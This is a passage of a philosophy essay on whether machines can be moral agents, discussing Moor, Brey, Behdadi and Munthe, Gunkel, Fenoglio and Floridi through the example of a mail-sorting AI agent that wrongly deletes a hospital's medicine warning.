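- **Explicit ethical agents** can pick out ethical information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's example is fictional: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
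- **Full ethical agents** can do this too, and also have features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adults are the main example.

Bad versions exist as well. A computer that a virus has turned into a sender of junk mail is an implicit unethical agent.

Both mail filters are ethical-impact agents, because they kept a warning from a patient. Neither is an implicit ethical agent, since nothing in its design protects her from its mistakes. Both would be implicit ethical agents if the programmers had made them hold doubtful messages in a folder for a month. Whether a filter learns doesn't affect this classification. Floridi and Sanders count only the learning filter as an agent, but Moor would rank a cash machine that never learns above it.

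The language-model agent is at least an implicit ethical agent if its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. It may also be an explicit one. If the woman asked it whether to tell a frightened relative about a bad diagnosis, it could probably set out the considerations on each side and suggest a compromise. Yet it deleted the hospital's warning without generating any text about the danger. This is compatible with Moor's view that a robot may decide well in some situations and badly in others. The agent might be an explicit ethical agent in conversation and a mere ethical-impact agent when it sorts mail. The secretary, by contrast, is a full ethical agent even when he deletes things without thinking.

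Moor recommends that engineers aim for explicit ethical agents. He thinks full ethical agents are too much to hope for in the foreseeable future and implicit ones are too little. He sees no reason why a robot must be conscious to decide well, since a chess program plays well without being conscious. He thought the most serious obstacle was probably the lack of common sense, an objection that language models have since weakened. He would judge a robot's success by comparing its justifications for its decisions with those of good human decision-makers. Language models already do fairly well on such comparisons, but a good justification may not reflect how the decision was made.

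The four kinds rest on different criteria, so they do not form a single scale. Whether something is an ethical-impact agent depends on its effects, and whether it is an explicit ethical agent depends on its abilities. Whether it is an implicit one seems to depend on its designers' reasons. Suppose one bank limits cash machine withdrawals to protect customers from thieves, and another does so only to refill its machines less often. The machines work in exactly the same way, but only the first bank's have an ethical consideration in their design, so only they seem to count as implicit ethical agents.

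### Brey's structural ethics

Brey thinks we can describe the moral importance of machines without calling them agents. He starts from the sociologist Bruno Latour's observation that he did not wear his seat belt purely by his own decision. The warning light in his car, the engineers who designed it and the police all helped to make him do it. Brey accepts this observation but not Latour's conclusion that people and things are both agents and that neither ever acts alone.

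He proposes adding a second branch to ethics. *Individual ethics*, the familiar branch, studies how people deliberate and act. *Structural ethics*, the new one, studies networks of people and things that together produce a good or bad result, and asks how we could arrange them better. To judge whether a surveillance system protects privacy, for example, we would look at the software, the operators, the rules they follow, and who can enter the monitoring room.

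A *moral factor* is anything in a network that helps to determine the result. It is positive if it helps people meet a moral standard and negative if it hinders them, and either kind can be intentional or accidental. Suppose the standard in the mail story is that patients should learn in time that a medicine is dangerous.

| Part of the network | Effect | Did anyone intend this effect? |
|---|---|---|
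| The hospital's list of patients who take the medicine | Positive | Yes |
| The word "Newsletter" in the subject line | Negative, because it misleads the reader | No |
| The rule that the learning filter has acquired | Negative, because it removes the message | No |
| A fault that copies all her mail to an old phone | Positive | No |
| A secretary who deletes the warning out of spite | Negative | Yes |

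Brey keeps individual ethics to account for the difference between the secretary and the faulty phone, which the table lists together. We would redesign the subject line and the filter, but our first response to the secretary would be to appeal for better behavior. Tracing the network also helps us decide which people are responsible, since it shows who could have prevented the result, though Brey would never assign responsibility to the filter.

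A system that we can both redesign and argue with is harder to classify. Brey thinks some artificial agents may come to deliberate about right and wrong. He also thinks they could meet his second condition for moral agency, that others expect them to behave morally, because we already expect manufacturers not to design products that do wrong. But this is an expectation about the manufacturers, and it gives their products no duties, just as expecting a bridge not to collapse gives the bridge no duty to stay up.

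Such systems would still fail his third condition, moral responsibility, because they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. He suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents". The term avoids wrongly implying that we can blame them, but it does not specify a system's abilities. It would cover both a machine that argued brilliantly about ethics but forgot every conversation and one that argued badly but kept every promise.

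### Asking what roles machines should have

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, argue that we should stop asking whether machines are moral agents. They describe a debate between a standard view, on which moral agents need rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, and a functionalist view like Floridi and Sanders's, on which certain kinds of behaviour are enough. They doubt that the two sides are discussing the same thing, because writers use many different concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them, and keep adding others, such as "surrogate agency" and "virtual" moral agency. Even if one side won, a hospital would still have to decide what to let its software do.

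They propose asking how far to include machines in practices whose participants we normally treat as moral agents. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's task, the harm it could do, and the wider social effects of working closely with it. We might let the mail agent sort messages but not erase them, or require it to ask before moving anything from a hospital. We can write such a rule and test whether it works without defining "moral agent".

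Moor adds a reason to separate these questions from questions about ability. A person may reasonably prefer to decide for herself what to eat, even if a robot might be competent to decide for her. But Moor also thinks a robot might distribute disaster aid more fairly than people do, and mentions the dangerously incompetent relief effort after Hurricane Katrina.

Abilities still matter, though, because we cannot sensibly give a machine a role without knowing whether it can perform it. Different roles need different abilities:

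| Role | What a machine would need |
|---|---|
| Sorting mail | To make few mistakes, especially with important messages |
| Advising on a moral problem | To find the considerations that matter and explain them |
| Making a promise | To remember it and be able to keep it |
| Accepting blame | To recognise that it did wrong, and perhaps to mind |

Behdadi and Munthe accept that the old arguments about consciousness and independence will come up again when we discuss roles. Their proposal is still an improvement, because we no longer have to find a single threshold for machines to cross. The mail agent could be ready for the first role, and perhaps the second, but not the others.

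I am less convinced by their suggestion that, when in doubt, we should treat something as a moral agent, since it would be worse to exclude a real one. Such caution makes sense for moral patients. If we are unsure whether a lobster feels pain, we lose little by assuming it does. But if we wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent, we may blame it for something its makers should answer for. Wrongly excluding a real moral agent would also be serious, because we would reprogram something we ought to reason with. But much of what is bad about this comes from wronging the machine, which assumes that it is also a moral patient.

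Behdadi and Munthe also point out a *demarcation problem*. A criterion strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude some people whom we should include, and loosening it to include them may let in some machines. For example, requiring participants to explain their reasons in words would exclude a man who lost his speech in a stroke and include a chatbot. We could instead ask whether someone acts on reasons, which the man can show by what he does. But we would then have to say what acting on reasons requires, so asking about roles does not let us avoid every general question about moral agency.

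### Standing that people confer

In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, David Gunkel (2013) finds a deeper fault in the categories of moral agent and moral patient. Philosophers often tie moral agency to personhood, and personhood to consciousness. But they disagree about what consciousness is, and nobody can observe it directly in anyone else. Gunkel concludes that if we applied the concept of a moral agent strictly, we could not be certain that we ourselves are moral agents.

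Gunkel thinks the concept of a moral patient fails in a similar way, because suffering is also private. A dental-training robot called Simroid cries out when students "hurt" it, so we cannot tell from cries alone whether something suffers. Floridi avoids the problem by counting everything that exists as a moral patient, but Gunkel objects that this still leaves someone with the power to choose the feature that qualifies others for concern. He suggests that moral standing may instead be something people confer on others in their dealings with them, which he calls an "honorarium", a word he borrows from Kay Foerst. He does not conclude whether machines have moral standing. *Towards a social-relational approach* similarly proposes basing moral consideration on how an entity's features appear to us in our relations with it, which does not require certainty about what the entity is really like.

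Gunkel is right that we have no agreed definition of consciousness and cannot be certain about other minds, but we can do without both. Doctors disagree about how to define "disease", yet measles clearly is one and left-handedness is not. An inquest needs good evidence of a person's motives, not certainty. Appearances can mislead us in both directions. A paralysed patient whose anaesthetic has worn off looks calm, and the robot Simroid cries out although we have no good reason to think that it feels anything. We correct both impressions by learning about the patient's drugs and the robot's design, which are facts about them rather than about our relationship with them.

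*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), a July preprint, gives a more precise account for language models. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score. If you assert that a medicine is safe, you take on a commitment. Others can ask what entitles you to say so, draw conclusions from your claim, and hold you responsible if it is false. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks with a language model, only the person keeps score. People decide whether the output is correct and are accountable for acting on it, and the output has no standing until a person takes it up.

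On this account, the mail agent did not make a false claim when it classed the warning as routine, because it had no commitments to break. If nobody read the sentence, it was not even a move in a conversation, although it may have contributed to the deletion. The people who gave the agent its task and permissions remain accountable.

Fenoglio holds that better models would not change this, because taking on a commitment requires a position among people who can challenge and sanction you. Similarly, a bystander may know as much about a crime as the witness in court, but only the witness has sworn an oath. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

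### Could people confer it wrongly?

If people confer moral standing, we need to know whether they can be wrong about it. In 1386 a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed for killing a child. The court was surely wrong to treat her as a criminal, because a sow cannot understand that killing a child is a crime. Yet the simplest version of the view implies that she was a criminal because the court treated her as one.

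People can also withhold standing wrongly. In the American slave states, the law punished enslaved people for crimes but did not let them make binding contracts or testify against white people. They could keep promises and tell the truth as well as anyone else, which is part of why the law was unjust. Gunkel himself calls it progress that women and enslaved people have gradually gained moral standing. It is hard to explain why this was progress, rather than just change, unless earlier generations had failed to recognise something about these people. Gunkel anticipates the charge of relativism but replies only briefly that the word need not be pejorative.

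Fenoglio acknowledges that communities can establish errors and manipulation as well as truth. He claims only to identify where people confer standing. His position is consistent, but when we design institutions for machines, we most need to know whether people confer standing well.

Driving licences illustrate how the two questions are related. Nobody has a licence until the authorities issue one, however well they drive. But the authorities ought to license people who can drive, and a licence issued to a blind man would be valid even though he should never have received it. Similarly, Fenoglio may be right that no ability could by itself give a language model standing in our practices, but an ability could still give us a good reason to grant that standing.

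Usefulness cannot be the only reason to hold a machine responsible. Behdadi and Munthe discuss the idea that we could hold machines responsible whenever doing so serves a valuable social purpose, and ask whether we should then do the same to infants. Blaming an infant would be unfair even if it made other people behave better. If we required no particular abilities, we could also give moral standing to almost anything, even a printer. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* describes a similar worry that, under undemanding accounts of moral status, many things that seem obviously to lack it may have it.

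### How much of the quarrel with Floridi is about words

Floridi and Himma agree that it makes no sense to blame a mail filter. Floridi still calls some filters moral agents, whereas Himma thinks the concept of moral agency includes accountability in the ordinary sense. They may mean different things by "moral agent". We can check by describing what the learning filter did without using the phrase and seeing whether they still disagree.

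| Question | Floridi | A typical critic |
|---|---|---|
| Did the filter cause harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it deserve blame? | No | No |
| Should someone correct or remove it? | Yes | Yes |
| Could its makers deserve blame? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the deletion evil? | Yes | No |

Floridi and Sanders define an evil action as one that does severe and unnecessary damage, and a critic can agree that the deletion did such damage. This mostly removes even the last disagreement, so the dispute over the learning filter is largely about words.

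The dispute is only partly verbal, because people draw conclusions from words. Someone told that a moral agent did something evil will normally infer that they may resent the agent. Floridi asks us not to draw this inference. Behdadi and Munthe object that separating moral agency from blame rules out, by definition alone, theories on which wrongdoers can deserve blame. Floridi could fairly answer that his opponents also rely on a definition when they say that only responsible beings are moral agents. Neither definition can show whether something that could never deserve blame can do wrong.

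There is also disagreement about what would happen if everyone adopted Floridi's vocabulary. Brey thinks that features we drop from a concept become less central in our thinking, so he doubts that we could use "moral agent" broadly and still remember that only people deliberate and bear responsibility. Fenoglio similarly fears that blaming AI makes human decisions look like the machine's. Floridi expects a benefit, since we would be less tempted to invent a human culprit when there is none. Psychologists could test these predictions by describing the same accident to two groups, calling the software a "moral agent" for one group and a "factor" for the other, and asking how much compensation the company should pay.

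The dispute about language-model agents is also about facts, since some people think these agents already respond to reasons and others think they cannot. Floridi's definition of a moral agent does not depend on who is right, but his account of blame does. He and Sanders say that we do not blame artificial agents because they "lack a psychological component", a reason that would no longer apply to an artificial agent with beliefs and intentions. Floridi and Himma would then both need to know whether its mental states were of the kind that blame requires, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed on every definition.
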